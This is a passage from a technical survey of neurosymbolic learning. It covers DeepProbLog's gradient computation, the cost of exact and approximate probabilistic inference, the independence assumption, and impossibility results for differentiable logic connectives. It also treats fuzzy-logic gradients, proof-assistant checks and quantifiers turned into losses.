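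To obtain these derivatives, DeepProbLog stores every intermediate result as a pair, a probability and its gradient. Adding two results adds both parts of the pair, and multiplying them applies the product rule. For the burglar alarm, the final pair contains the probability 0.14 and derivatives of 0.45 for the earthquake and 0.4 for the burglary. The chain rule then carries the gradient into a network with weights $\theta$:

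$$\nabla_\theta \text{loss} = \text{loss}'(P) \, \left( \frac{\partial P}{\partial o_1} \nabla_\theta o_1 + \dots + \frac{\partial P}{\partial o_m} \nabla_\theta o_m \right),$$

where $P$ is the probability of the query, $o_1, \dots, o_m$ are the network's outputs and $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The logic program needs to know nothing about the inside of the network, and ordinary backpropagation does the rest.

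The fuller account in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019) compares this method with a convolutional network that takes both images and picks one of the 19 possible sums directly. Accuracy on test pairs depended on the number of training pairs:

| Training pairs | Direct network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 93.5% | 97.2% |
| 3,000 | 78.3% | 92.2% |
| 300 | 23.6% | 67.2% |

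The result for 300 pairs varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. DeepProbLog was also given the definition of addition, whereas the direct network had to infer it from examples. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of correct background knowledge, which is greatest when data are scarce.

The rule also makes the digit classifier reusable. With a program for adding two-digit numbers, the classifier from the single-digit task reached 93.4% accuracy without further training. Training on 15,000 two-digit examples raised this to 95.2%, while the direct network reached 60.9% with the same data. In another test, the experimenters replaced 80% of the sums with random numbers. DeepProbLog's accuracy fell to 46.4%, but it rose to 73.2% when they added a fact to the program to represent the possibility that a label was corrupt. The program also learned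 the probability of that fact, estimating it at 0.803, close to the true value of 0.8.

### The cost of counting

With $n$ facts there are $2^n$ worlds. A 4-by-4 grid of points has 24 edges, so a formula about paths on it has about 16.8 million worlds to check. Better algorithms avoid listing them all, but exact weighted model counting is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of an arbitrary formula. This is because, if every fact has a probability of 0.5, every world has a probability of $2^{-n}$, so multiplying the formula's probability by $2^n$ gives the number of worlds that satisfy it. Just finding out whether that number is above zero is the satisfiability problem, for which no known algorithm is fast on all formulas.

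The standard response is to do the hard computation once, before training. A compiler rewrites the formula as a circuit of "and" and "or" gates, then replaces each "and" with multiplication and each "or" with addition. This gives the right probability only for some ways of writing the formula. For the burglar alarm, "burglary or earthquake" would become $0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3$, which counts the world with both events twice. The equivalent formula "burglary, or no burglary and an earthquake" becomes $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.28$, which is correct.

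The rewritten formula gives the correct probability because it has two properties. It is deterministic, so the alternatives under each "or" can never be true together, and adding their probabilities counts no world twice. It is also decomposable, so the parts of each "and" share no facts, and their probabilities multiply if the facts are independent. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) also relies on smoothness, which requires the alternatives under an "or" to involve the same facts. Smoothness matters when the weights of a fact and its negation don't add up to 1.

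Evaluating such a circuit takes one pass from the facts up to the final gate. A second pass runs back from the final gate and gives the derivative for every fact. Each addition passes its derivative on unchanged, and each multiplication scales it by the values of the other inputs. Both passes take time proportional to the number of connections in the circuit, so computing the gradient takes about as long as computing the value. The circuit depends on the formula, not the probabilities, so training can reuse it at every step.

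The circuit's size depends on how much it has to keep track of. For "exactly one of $n$ facts", it needs only the probability that no fact so far is true and the probability that exactly one is. In the example, these are 0.4 and 0.6 after A. After B, the second becomes $0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.54$. Each further fact adds only a few gates, so the size grows in proportion to $n$, whereas the formula as Xu and colleagues first write it takes about $n^2$ operations.

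A ranking needs a much larger circuit. A circuit that fills the positions one at a time has to track which items it has already placed, so it needs a running total for every possible set of items. Four types of sushi have 16 such sets, but 30 types would have more than a billion. Circuits stay small when the facts interact only in small, loosely connected groups, a property that computer scientists measure by a formula's treewidth. When many facts constrain each other at once, the circuit can grow exponentially, and its running time grows with it. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) still lists this growth as an open difficulty for neurosymbolic methods, which combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning. It adds that some of the difficulty is inherent in the problems and that approximation remains worth pursuing.

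### Approximate inference

The simplest approximation is to draw random worlds and calculate the fraction that satisfy the formula, but this fails when the formula is very improbable, which is when a training signal is most needed. If the formula has a probability of one in a million at the start of training, a thousand samples will almost certainly contain no satisfying world. The estimate is then zero, and its logarithm can't be used as a loss because it is undefined.

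A search can do better by fixing one fact at a time. In the burglar example, a burglary always sets off the alarm, so once the search makes "burglary" true, it can add 0.1 to the total without considering earthquakes. If it stops there, the probability of an alarm is known to lie between 0.1 and 1. Exploring the case of an earthquake without a burglary raises the lower bound to 0.28. *DPNL* (2026) uses this kind of search for neurosymbolic learning and adds procedures that try to settle the query before every fact has a value. It also has an approximate version that lets users trade accuracy for speed by setting a time limit per example.

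Other methods compile an approximate representation of the formula and compress it as they build it. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) divides this process into three steps and examines where approximation does the least harm. Its method approximates parts of the formula with tensor trains, which are chains of small arrays that stand in for one very large table. It then multiplies these approximations exactly and compresses the products. On six tasks involving Sudoku, arithmetic and scene interpretation, the resulting probabilities were orders of magnitude more accurate than those of earlier methods. The networks also learned better, but only on tasks where the parts of the formula interact tightly. When the interactions are weak, a crude estimate may already give an adequate gradient.

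Engineers have also worked on speeding up the exact computation. *REASON* (2026) aims to accelerate probabilistic logical reasoning. Among earlier projects, KLay speeds up arithmetic circuits and Lobster runs neurosymbolic programs on graphics processors. Faster hardware allows larger circuits, but it cannot keep up with exponential growth in their size.

### The independence problem

Every calculation so far has assumed that the facts are independent once the input is fixed. The network then needs only one output per fact instead of one per world, but it can no longer express some reasonable beliefs. Suppose a blurred image shows either A or B but not both, and nothing favours either. "A only" and "B only" should then each have a probability of 0.5, which makes the formula "exactly one of A and B" certain. A and B also each have a probability of 0.5. But if the network outputs 0.5 for each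 fact and the loss treats the facts as independent, each of the four worlds has a probability of 0.25. The formula then has a probability of only 0.5, and the semantic loss is $\ln 2$, or 0.69.

Training can remove this loss only by making the network certain. At 0.5 and 0.5 the gradient is zero, but the balance is unstable. If A starts slightly ahead, the gradient lowers B, which raises A, and the outputs move towards 1 and 0, where the loss is zero. The network is then certain of the wrong answer for half of such images.

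Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues prove in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) that this happens for formulas in general. Independent outputs give a formula a probability of 1 only if some of them are exactly 0 or 1 and those values alone guarantee the formula. When the outputs for some facts are strictly between 0 and 1, independence gives every combination of those facts' truth values a positive probability. If any of these combinations makes the formula false, the formula's probability is below 1.

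The main example is a traffic light that must not show red and green together. The loss is zero only if the probability of red or the probability of green is 0, so the network has to assign probability 0 to one of the lights even without evidence against either. If exactly one light must be on, the loss is zero at only two points, and no path of zero loss connects them. Digit addition has the same structure. A network that has settled on the wrong pair of digits must pass through higher losses to reach the right pair, which makes training harder.

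This certainty is harmless when the input makes the answer clear, as a sharp image of a 3 does. Labelled data can also counteract it, because cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes. It is most harmful when inputs are ambiguous or partly hidden, because that is when a user most needs to know that the network is unsure.

Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, blame the training data instead, pointing out that van Krieken and colleagues used only examples that satisfy the formula. In their own version of the traffic light, a pair of handwritten digits represents the two lights, with 1 for on and 0 for off, and the label states only whether the pair obeys the rule. When the training data included pairs that break the rule as well as pairs that obey it, two networks with independent outputs learned to recognise the digits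 almost perfectly. Without the pairs that break the rule, the networks always answered that both lights were off. A single network with one output for each of the four worlds did worse, although it should have been more flexible. It gave most of the probability to the same allowed world for every allowed input.

These experiments show that violating examples can supply information that the formula alone does not, but they don't refute the theorem. Many specifications have no violating examples, because real data always satisfy them. Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires describe the loss without violating examples as a truncated version of the original, but Xu and colleagues' definition contains only the probability that the formula is true. In the traffic-light task, the labels leave nothing ambiguous, because only a pair of ones breaks the rule, which is enough to identify both digits.

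Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) replied in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* with a task in which the ambiguity remains. Each input is a pair of digits, each 0 or 1, labelled as the same or different, and the data include both labels. All 20 networks with independent outputs learned to predict the label, but 11 of them read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0, an example of what researchers call a reasoning shortcut. Nothing in the data favours either reading, so a network that reflected this ambiguity would give each a probability of 0.5. A network with independent outputs cannot do that and still predict the label.

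A network with one output per world doesn't assume independence, so it can represent uncertainty between the two possible readings, but it learned to do so only after the loss was changed. The semantic loss is equally low for any split of the probability between the allowed worlds, even if one world gets all of it. The replacement loss penalises a low probability for any allowed world, and with it the network learned to give 0.5 to each reading. Van Krieken and colleagues agree that even a more expressive network drifts towards certainty when trained on the usual loss.

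### More expressive outputs

One output per world is practical only for a handful of facts. A mixture, in which the network produces several sets of independent outputs and a weight for each set, requires less computation. For the blurred image, two sets with weights of 0.5 are enough. One set makes A certain and B impossible, and the other does the reverse. The probability of a formula under a mixture is the weighted average of its probabilities under the separate sets, so the same circuit can evaluate it. In their 2024 paper, van Krieken and colleagues prove that with two sets the zero-loss solutions are always connected. However, representing every possible belief about the allowed worlds can take exponentially many sets.

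*Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Ahmed et al., 2022) replaces the network's ordinary output layer with a semantic probabilistic layer. This layer sets the probability of every world that breaks the formula to zero and scales up the rest to add up to 1. With outputs of 0.6 and 0.3 and the formula "exactly one", "A only" gets $0.42 / 0.54 = 0.78$ and "B only" gets $0.12 / 0.54 = 0.22$. With outputs of 0.5 and 0.5, each gets 0.5, a belief that independent outputs could not express. The formula now has a probability of 1 whatever the weights are, so training needs no logical loss and can just maximise the probability of the correct labels.

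This guarantee is stronger than what a low semantic loss provides, because it holds for every input, including those far from the training data. It covers only the formula, so the layer can still output the wrong world among those the formula allows. The method needs a compiled circuit for the formula. To model dependencies between outputs, the layer represents the network's probability distribution over them as a second circuit, whose structure must be compatible with the first. These requirements make the method hard to scale to problems with very many facts.

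*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) avoids the second circuit by predicting the facts in stages. The model starts with every fact hidden and reveals a few at a time, and each prediction depends on the facts already revealed. Within a stage the facts are independent, so the usual counting methods still apply. For the blurred image, the model can reveal A as true or false with equal probability and then give B the opposite value. If it revealed both in the same stage, it could still violate the formula. Training is more complicated because the correct facts are unknown, so the model has to sample plausible ones that fit the label. The paper reports the best accuracy among comparable neurosymbolic methods on tasks that include rule-based driving and planning paths across images of terrain.

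## Which logical laws conflict with useful gradients?

The connectives of DL2 and the fuzzy logics take less compute than exact probabilities, but rewriting a formula in an equivalent form can change its loss. Choosing a different operation for "and" cannot remove this drawback without giving up another desired property, because some of the desired properties provably exclude each other.

The logics are easier to compare if a higher value always means a truer formula. A DL2 loss of 0.5 then becomes a value of −0.5, and training raises the value.

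### Two lists of requirements

A logician expects "and" to obey these laws, where $x$, $y$ and $z$ are the values of formulas:

- Commutativity: $x \wedge y = y \wedge x$.
- Associativity: $x \wedge (y \wedge z) = (x \wedge y) \wedge z$, so parentheses don't matter.
- Idempotence: $x \wedge x = x$, so repeating a requirement changes nothing.
- A matching implication: $x \wedge y \le z$ exactly when $y \le (x \Rightarrow z)$. This makes $x \Rightarrow z$ the largest value that one can combine with $x$ without exceeding $z$.

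For an optimiser, the operation should be smooth, its gradient should not vanish over large regions, and it should have the shadow-lifting property. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020) introduced the term "shadow-lifting" in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, which studies how robots can learn tasks written in signal temporal logic (STL). The usual "and" in STL is the minimum. Improving any part other than the worst leaves the minimum unchanged, so the worst part overshadows the others.

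### The impossibility result

No operation can be idempotent, associative and shadow-lifting at once. The proof is shortest if shadow-lifting means that the operation is strictly increasing in each argument. For any two values $a$ and $b$:

$$\begin{aligned}
a \wedge (a \wedge b) = (a \wedge a) \wedge b = a \wedge b \quad &\text{so} \quad a \wedge b = b \\
(a \wedge b) \wedge b = a \wedge (b \wedge b) = a \wedge b \quad &\text{so} \quad a \wedge b = a
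\end{aligned}$$

The equalities on the left use only associativity and idempotence. In the first line, combining $a$ with $a \wedge b$ gives the same result as combining $a$ with $b$. A strictly increasing function never takes the same value twice, so $a \wedge b$ and $b$ must be equal. The same argument applied to the other side gives the second line. Together the two lines imply $a = b$ for any two values, which is absurd.

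Any two of idempotence, associativity and shadow-lifting are compatible. The minimum is idempotent and associative. DL2's sum is associative and shadow-lifting, and so is the product of positive numbers. The average is idempotent and shadow-lifting.

Varnai and Dimarogonas define shadow-lifting more narrowly, however. For an "and" of $M$ parts, written $\mathcal{A}$, they require

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{A}(a_1, \dots, a_M)}{\partial a_i} > 0 \quad \text{where } a_1 = \dots = a_M = a, \text{ for every } a \neq 0.$$

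This covers only points where all parts have the same value. Elsewhere the operation's value may stay the same or even fall when a part improves, so the proof above doesn't apply. Affeldt and colleagues credit Varnai and Dimarogonas with proving the impossibility, but Varnai and Dimarogonas give only a remark with an example. If "and" were associative and idempotent, the lists 1, 1, $1+\varepsilon$ and 1, $1+\varepsilon$, $1+\varepsilon$ would both reduce to 1 and $1+\varepsilon$, although the second list should score higher.

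The result still holds under the narrower definition if the operation is differentiable where its arguments are equal. Fix $a$ and let $g(y) = a \wedge y$. Associativity and idempotence give $g(g(y)) = g(y)$ and $g(a) = a$. Differentiating at $y = a$ gives $g'(a)^2 = g'(a)$, and since $g'(a)$ is positive, it must be 1. The derivative with respect to the other argument is 1 for the same reason. Raising both arguments from $a$ to $a + \varepsilon$ would therefore raise the result by about $2\varepsilon$, but idempotence makes it rise by exactly $\varepsilon$.

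Under the narrower definition, the label "shadow-lifting" guarantees less. *Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization* (2021) describes the property as an increase "when making partial progress towards the task specification", and a reader could easily assume that this applies everywhere.

### A connective that gives up associativity

Varnai and Dimarogonas keep idempotence and shadow-lifting and drop associativity. They also want the connective to be sound, meaning that its value is at least 0 exactly when the formula holds. This rules out the average, which is idempotent and shadow-lifting but gives −1 and 3 a value of 1, although the part with value −1 is false.

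Soundness limits how smooth the connective can be. If one part is 0 and the other is positive, a sound and continuous "and" must equal 0, because its sign changes when the first part's does. If it were differentiable at (0, 0), both partial derivatives there would therefore be 0, and for small $\varepsilon > 0$ it would change by much less than $\varepsilon$ between (0, 0) and $(\varepsilon, \varepsilon)$. But idempotence requires it to rise by $\varepsilon$. Varnai and Dimarogonas therefore require a continuous gradient only where a single part is the smallest.

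Let $m$ be the smallest of the values $a_1, \dots, a_M$. If $m = 0$, their connective gives 0. Otherwise, let $d_i = (a_i - m)/|m|$ measure how far each value is from the smallest, and give each part the weight $w_i = e^{-\nu d_i}$. In this notation, which is slightly simpler than the original, the connective is the weighted average

$$\mathcal{A}(a_1, \dots, a_M) = \frac{w_1 b_1 + \dots + w_M b_M}{w_1 + \dots + w_M},$$

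where $b_i = a_i$ if $m$ is positive and $b_i = m \, e^{-d_i}$ if $m$ is negative.

The smallest value has the largest weight. If it is negative, every $b_i$ is negative too, so a true part can't make up for a false one. As the parameter $\nu > 0$ grows, the smallest value dominates more strongly and the connective approaches the minimum.

In the running example, $a \le c$ has the value $c - a$ and $b \le c$ has the value $c - b$. With logits a = 2.5, b = 1.0 and c = 0.4, these values are −2.1 and −0.6. For $\nu = 3$, the setting in Varnai and Dimarogonas's simulations, the connective gives −1.987, slightly above the minimum of −2.1.

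If the second comparison improves from −0.6 to −0.5 while the first stays the same, the result falls to −1.997. A training step on this value would therefore raise the logit of b, although b is already too high. This follows from the requirements. Besides those above, Varnai and Dimarogonas require the result to lie between the smallest and largest values and to scale with them, so that doubling every value doubles the result. They prove that when one part is −1 and the other grows without limit, the result of a connective with all these properties must return to −1. The result starts at −1 when both parts are −1 and rises at first, so it must fall later. For $\nu = 3$ it peaks at about −0.92, when the second part is about −0.63.

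Giving up associativity also means that parentheses affect training. When all $M$ parts of an "and" have the same value, the derivative with respect to each part is $1/M$. Each part of "A and B and C" then gets a third of the gradient, while in "A and (B and C)", A gets half and B and C get a quarter each. A tool that uses this connective has to treat a list of requirements as one operation and avoid regrouping it.

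Varnai and Dimarogonas tested the connective on a simulated robot that had to visit two nearby regions at least once every four seconds. They compared it with the minimum and with an earlier connective based on arithmetic and geometric means, which is also shadow-lifting. A built-in controller guided the robot's exploration to varying degrees. The table gives the share of 25 runs that found a solution within the robot's speed limit.

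| Connective | No guidance | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Arithmetic and geometric means | 48% | 28% | 92% |
| New connective | 60% | 100% | 100% |

With the new connective, the learning algorithm met the specification 20–25% sooner than with the minimum, but without guidance it found a feasible solution less often. The connective based on means did worst, so shadow-lifting alone is not enough. Varnai and Dimarogonas suspect that this connective rewards large improvements in single parts too much and its jumps don't suit the algorithm. The algorithm tries random variations of the controller and moves towards the best ones without using the connective's gradient, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about gradient descent on a neural network.

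### Where fuzzy gradients vanish

T-norms, a class of fuzzy "and" operators, are associative and commutative by definition, so the impossibility result means that a t-norm cannot have both idempotence and shadow-lifting, and most have neither. Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, worked out which inputs receive a gradient from each operator.

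Gödel's minimum and maximum pass a gradient to only one input, and Van Krieken and colleagues prove that the same is true of any combination of such operations. Each training step on a Gödel formula with a thousand atomic statements therefore corrects at most one of them, although the computer has to evaluate all of them to find it. The choice of input can also switch back and forth. In "(A or B) and (not A or C)", with A, B and C starting at 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, gradient ascent raises A until it passes 0.5, then lowers it again, and gets stuck near 0.5. From random starting values, gradient ascent made this formula fully true in 88.8% of runs.

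Łukasiewicz's "and" of $n$ parts has a nonzero gradient only if the parts' average truth value exceeds $(n-1)/n$. If the truth values are drawn uniformly at random, the probability of this is $1/n!$, which is one half for two parts and 1 in 362,880 for the nine comparisons of a ten-class problem. Yager's "and" with $r = 2$ has a nonzero gradient only within a distance of 1 from the point where every part is fully true. This region covers 79% of the possible combinations of truth values for two parts and 0.6% for nine. A network's truth values are not uniformly random, so these figures are not estimates of how often training stalls, but they show how quickly the region with a nonzero gradient shrinks as the formula gets longer.

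The product has a nonzero gradient whenever all its parts are positive, but the derivative for one part is the product of the others. If nine parts are all 0.5, each derivative is $0.5^8 \approx 0.004$, so the gradient is weakest when the formula is furthest from true. Taking the logarithm solves this, because the derivative of $\log x_1 + \dots + \log x_n$ with respect to $x_i$ is $1/x_i$, which depends only on $x_i$ and is larger when $x_i$ is lower. But the result is a negative number instead of a truth value, so the logarithm works only for the outermost "and", whose result no other connective uses.

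Another remedy is to remove the cut-off at 0 from Yager's "and" and rescale the result to lie between 0 and 1. For $r = 2$ this gives 1 minus the root-mean-square error familiar from ordinary regression. The rescaled operator is idempotent and gives every part below 1 a gradient, but it is no longer associative, as the impossibility result requires.

Whichever fuzzy "and" one chooses, the law for a matching implication makes that implication flat on at least half of all inputs. The law requires that $(x \text{ and } y) \le z$ exactly when $y \le (x \Rightarrow z)$. Combining $x$ with 1 gives $x$, so setting $y = 1$ shows that $x \le z$ exactly when $1 \le (x \Rightarrow z)$. The implication must therefore equal 1 whenever its conclusion is at least as true as its premise. This flat region is harmless if the implication really is true, but van Krieken and colleagues point out that a premise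 of 0.499 and a conclusion of 0.5 also give an implication of 1, even though the network's outputs for both are uncertain.

Where Gödel's matching implication is not flat, only the conclusion receives a gradient. If the premise is 0.1 and the conclusion 0, training raises the conclusion, although the network is fairly confident that both are false. The Reichenbach implication, $1 - x + xz$, gives the premise a gradient too. Its derivative is $x$ with respect to the conclusion $z$ and $-(1 - z)$ with respect to the premise $x$. Training therefore raises the conclusion most when the premise is true and lowers the premise most when the conclusion is false. Lowering the premise can satisfy the formula in an unintended way. The Reichenbach implication also doesn't match the product "and". When premise and conclusion are both 0.5, it gives 0.75, whereas the matching implication gives 1.

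Van Krieken and colleagues used formulas to help train a network when only some of the data had labels. The largest improvements over training on the labels alone came from combining operators from different fuzzy logics, but these combinations no longer satisfy the usual logical laws. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) also reports a need to mix operators and finds the logarithm of the product the most effective way to express "for all". It adds that the field still lacks a proper empirical comparison of methods that use logical background knowledge.

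### What the proof assistants confirmed

Many of these properties rest on long calculations that are easy to get wrong. Affeldt and colleagues checked them in the proof assistant Coq in 2024, and in 2026 under its new name, Rocq. In the 2024 work, a logic is sound if its values for "true" and "false" agree with Boolean truth. Łukasiewicz's and Yager's logics are not sound in this sense.

DL2 and the logic of Varnai and Dimarogonas are sound only for formulas without "not". In the latter, $3 = 3$ has the value 0, which counts as true. Negation changes the sign, so "not $3 = 3$" is also 0 and counts as true. Affeldt and colleagues considered reserving $+\infty$ for "true" and $-\infty$ for "false", but no formula built from comparisons reaches those values, so soundness would hold trivially. Excluding 0 would create a point where the function has no derivative.

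Besides the mistaken claim about Yager's logic, the formalisation exposed an error in the ratio rule for $x \le y$. The earlier work had assumed that the rule always gives a number between 0 and 1, as it should, but for $x = 2$ and $y = -1$ it gives $1 - 3/1 = -2$. Logits are often negative, so this could easily happen in practice. The corrected rule replaces negative results with 0.

The formalisation also completed the proof that Varnai and Dimarogonas's connective is shadow-lifting, which required adding L'Hôpital's rule to Coq's library. According to Affeldt and colleagues, the original proof treats only the case where the smallest value is positive. In their preprint, however, Varnai and Dimarogonas prove the negative case and omit the positive one to save space. The Coq definition, as printed, requires a positive derivative only at positive values, although this logic also has negative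 values and DL2's values are never above 0. Shadow-lifting also holds at negative values, where the derivatives are $1/M$ and 1, but the printed definition does not require a proof of this.

Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, ask which logics form a residuated lattice. This is a set of values with three ingredients: a minimum and a maximum, a second "and" that is associative and commutative and has a neutral element, and an implication that matches the second "and". All four fuzzy logics qualify. So does DL2, if the maximum serves as "or" in place of its product and a new implication replaces the old one. In terms of losses, the new implication is

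$$L(A \Rightarrow B) = \max(L(B) - L(A),\, 0).$$

This rule satisfies the algebraic law but can give a positive loss to a formula that is true in Boolean logic. For example, when A fails by 0.6 and B by 2.1, "if A then B" is true because A is false, but its loss is 1.5. DL2's original translation, "not A or B", gives a loss of 0.

A residuated lattice offers a way to accommodate the impossibility result because it has two kinds of "and". In DL2, the minimum is idempotent and the sum is shadow-lifting. An engineer could use the minimum where a repeated requirement should count once and the sum where every part should receive a gradient.

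Varnai and Dimarogonas's connective is not associative, so it can't form a residuated lattice. As $\nu$ grows without limit, the connective becomes the minimum, which can form one but is not shadow-lifting and so loses the useful gradients.

Affeldt and colleagues also study proof systems, which derive formulas from other formulas by fixed rules. A proof system is sound if every inequality between truth values that it derives is correct. Soundness doesn't require agreement with Boolean truth, so Łukasiewicz's logic can have a sound proof system even though the logic fails the 2024 test. The 2026 work confirms the known systems for Gödel, Łukasiewicz and product logic and adds new ones for DL2 and for the limit of Varnai and Dimarogonas's logic. Only product logic and DL2 combine such a system with a residuated lattice and shadow-lifting, and Affeldt and colleagues consider these two the most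 promising.

Where a logic in the table has two "and" operators, "idempotent" and "shadow-lifting" describe the second. "Shadow-lifting" has its narrow meaning here. "Sound" means that the logic agrees with Boolean truth on formulas without implications. Every "and" in the table is commutative.

| Logic | Associative | Idempotent | Shadow-lifting | Sound | Residuated lattice | Weakness of the gradient of "and" |
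|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | reaches only one part |
| Łukasiewicz | yes | no | no | no | yes | zero unless almost every part is nearly true |
| Yager (finite $r$) | yes | no | no | no | yes | zero over a region that grows with the number of parts |
| Product | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | tiny when many parts are low |
| DL2 | yes | no | yes | without "not" | with a new implication | zero for comparisons that already hold |
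| Varnai and Dimarogonas (finite $\nu$) | no | yes | yes | without "not" | no | can point the wrong way when parts differ |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas (limit of large $\nu$) | yes | yes | no | without "not" | yes | reaches only one part |

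## How are "for every input" and "at every moment" turned into a loss?

The connectives compared so far combine a finite list of numbers. "For every input in this box" acts as an "and" with one part per input, and a box of real-valued inputs contains infinitely many. Most versions of "and" break down at that length. DL2's sum is infinite if the loss exceeds 0.001 at infinitely many inputs, and a product of infinitely many truth values of 0.9 is 0. The maximum still works. If $L(x)$ is the logical loss at input $x$, the loss of the quantified formula over a box $B$ is the supremum

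$$\sup_{x \in B} L(x),$$

the smallest number that $L(x)$ never exceeds.

*Continuous first order logic and local stability* (2008), which covers logics with real truth values, states that "exists" can only be carried over as an infimum and "for every" only as a supremum. A "for every" formula should have a loss of at most $r$ exactly when the loss $L(x)$ is at most $r$ at every $x$, and only the supremum has this property.

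The supremum of a network's loss over the box is very hard to compute, because the loss can have many separate peaks and evaluating it at finitely many inputs leaves the other inputs unchecked. Certified training computes an upper bound instead, but most property-driven training uses a method that needs less computation.

### Search, averages and generalised means

The usual substitute is adversarial search, in which PGD takes gradient steps to increase the loss inside the box and returns the input where it stops. Ślusarz and colleagues observe that DL2 handles quantifiers empirically, outside the logical language. The loss at the returned input is a lower bound on the supremum. A positive DL2 loss there disproves the formula, but if the loss is zero, the formula may still fail at another input. Training can also lower the loss that the search finds without lowering the supremum, for example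 by flattening the loss around the search's starting points.

Nested quantifiers are worse because the computed loss can be wrong in either direction. To evaluate "for every position there is a steering angle that avoids the obstacle", an inner search looks for the angle with the lowest loss, and an outer search looks for the position where that loss is highest. Missing the best angle makes the result too high, and missing the worst position makes it too low. Because the result may be too high, even a positive loss no longer refutes the formula.

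Suppose a network satisfies a formula on 99.9% of a box by volume and violates it by 1.0 on the rest. The supremum of the violation is 1, and a search returns 1 if it reaches the bad region and 0 if it doesn't. DL2's loss is 0 everywhere outside that region, so it has no gradient there to guide the search, and 20 random starts succeed only about 2% of the time. A signed violation such as $a - c$ keeps varying where the formula holds, so its slope may guide the search to the bad region from far away.

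The average loss over the box is 0.001. In practice a program estimates it from random inputs, and a sample of 100 contains no violation 90% of the time. Between the average and the maximum lie the generalised means, or $p$-means,

$$M_p = \left( \int_B L(x)^p \, dx \right)^{1/p},$$

where the integral stands for the average over the box. At $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and it rises towards the maximum as $p$ grows. In the example it equals $0.001^{1/p}$.

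| Substitute for "for every" | Value when the true worst loss is 1 |
|---|---|
| Search that reaches the bad region | 1 |
| Search that misses it | 0 |
| Average over 100 random inputs | 0 in 90% of samples |
| Exact average ($p = 1$) | 0.001 |
| Generalised mean, $p = 2$ | 0.03 |
| Generalised mean, $p = 10$ | 0.50 |
| Generalised mean, $p = 100$ | 0.93 |

The exponent also determines how much weight training gives to larger violations. If two equally common inputs violate the formula by 1.0 and 0.5, they get equal weight at $p = 1$, but at $p = 10$ the larger violation gets 512 times as much. Training with a moderate $p$ can correct many bad inputs at once, whereas training with the maximum corrects only the worst.

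A large $p$ doesn't help if the sample misses the bad region, because the estimate is then 0 for every $p$. One input in a thousand is also a generous assumption for images. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so if the violations fill a box half as wide as the input region in every dimension, their share of the volume is $2^{-784}$, or about $10^{-236}$. No feasible sample would contain a violation, and even the exact generalised mean reaches half of the true violation only at $p = 784$. Adversarial search remains the usual choice for images because it can follow a slope towards regions that random sampling would miss.

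### Quantifiers as integrals

Capucci (2024), in *On Quantifiers for Quantitative Reasoning*, proposes generalised means as the meaning of the quantifiers themselves. An earlier system, described in *Continuous integration logic* (2019), already had the integral as a quantifier. Capucci's truth values run from 0 to infinity, and a value of at least 1 can count as true. "Not A" is $1/A$ and "if A then B" is $B/A$. "Exists" is the generalised mean with exponent $p$, while "for every" has exponent $-p$, which gives low truth values the most influence. Taking $\ell = -\ln v$ turns a truth value $v$ into a signed loss that is at most 0 when the formula counts as true. "For every" then becomes

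$$\frac{1}{p} \ln \int_B e^{p \, \ell(x)} \, dx.$$

Several familiar laws hold exactly. "There is an $x$ with A" equals "not for every $x$, not A", and the order of two "for every" quantifiers doesn't matter. "For every $x$, if B then A" equals "if B, then for every $x$, A", provided B doesn't mention $x$.

Capucci was trying to explain in what sense softmax is a soft version of argmax. The statement "c has the largest logit" means that every class has a logit no higher than c's. With the logits of the running example (a = 2.5, b = 1.0, c = 2.0), $p = 1$ and a sum over the classes in place of the average, its loss is

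$$\ln\left(e^{0.5} + e^{-1} + e^{0}\right) = 1.10,$$

which is the cross-entropy. As $p$ grows, the loss falls to 0.5, the larger of the two violations. The usual prediction loss and the worst violation are therefore the same formula at two settings of $p$.

A sum of this kind is never below the true maximum, so a loss of at most 0 guarantees that the formula holds. An average gives no such guarantee, because it is never above the maximum and can be below it. For a continuous box only the average is available, since the sum would be infinite. Suppose the formula holds by a margin of 0.5 on 99.9% of the box and fails by 1.0 on the rest. At $p = 1$ the loss is −0.50, so the formula counts as true. The loss becomes positive only when $p$ exceeds about 6.9, because at lower $p$ the inputs that satisfy the formula outweigh those that violate it.

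A formula that holds throughout a box also holds throughout every part of it, but the average loss can be higher on a part than on the whole box. In the earlier example, it rises from 0.001 to 0.01 when the box is narrowed to a tenth that contains all the violations. Capucci's law that a smaller domain never makes "for every" harder to satisfy therefore requires the part to keep its original share of the weight.

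A bigger obstacle is that Capucci's logic has no ordinary proof system, because two valid steps don't always combine into a third. Capucci measures how strongly $\varphi$ entails $\psi$ by the truth value of "for every $x$, if $\varphi(x)$ then $\psi(x)$". Take two equally likely inputs at which $\varphi$ has the values 9 and 1, $\psi$ has 3 and 1, and $\sigma$ has 1 and 1. With $p = 1$, $\varphi$ entails $\psi$ to degree 1/2, and $\psi$ entails $\sigma$ to degree 1/2. Chaining the two steps should guarantee that $\varphi$ entails $\sigma$ to degree at least 1/4, but the actual degree is 1/5.

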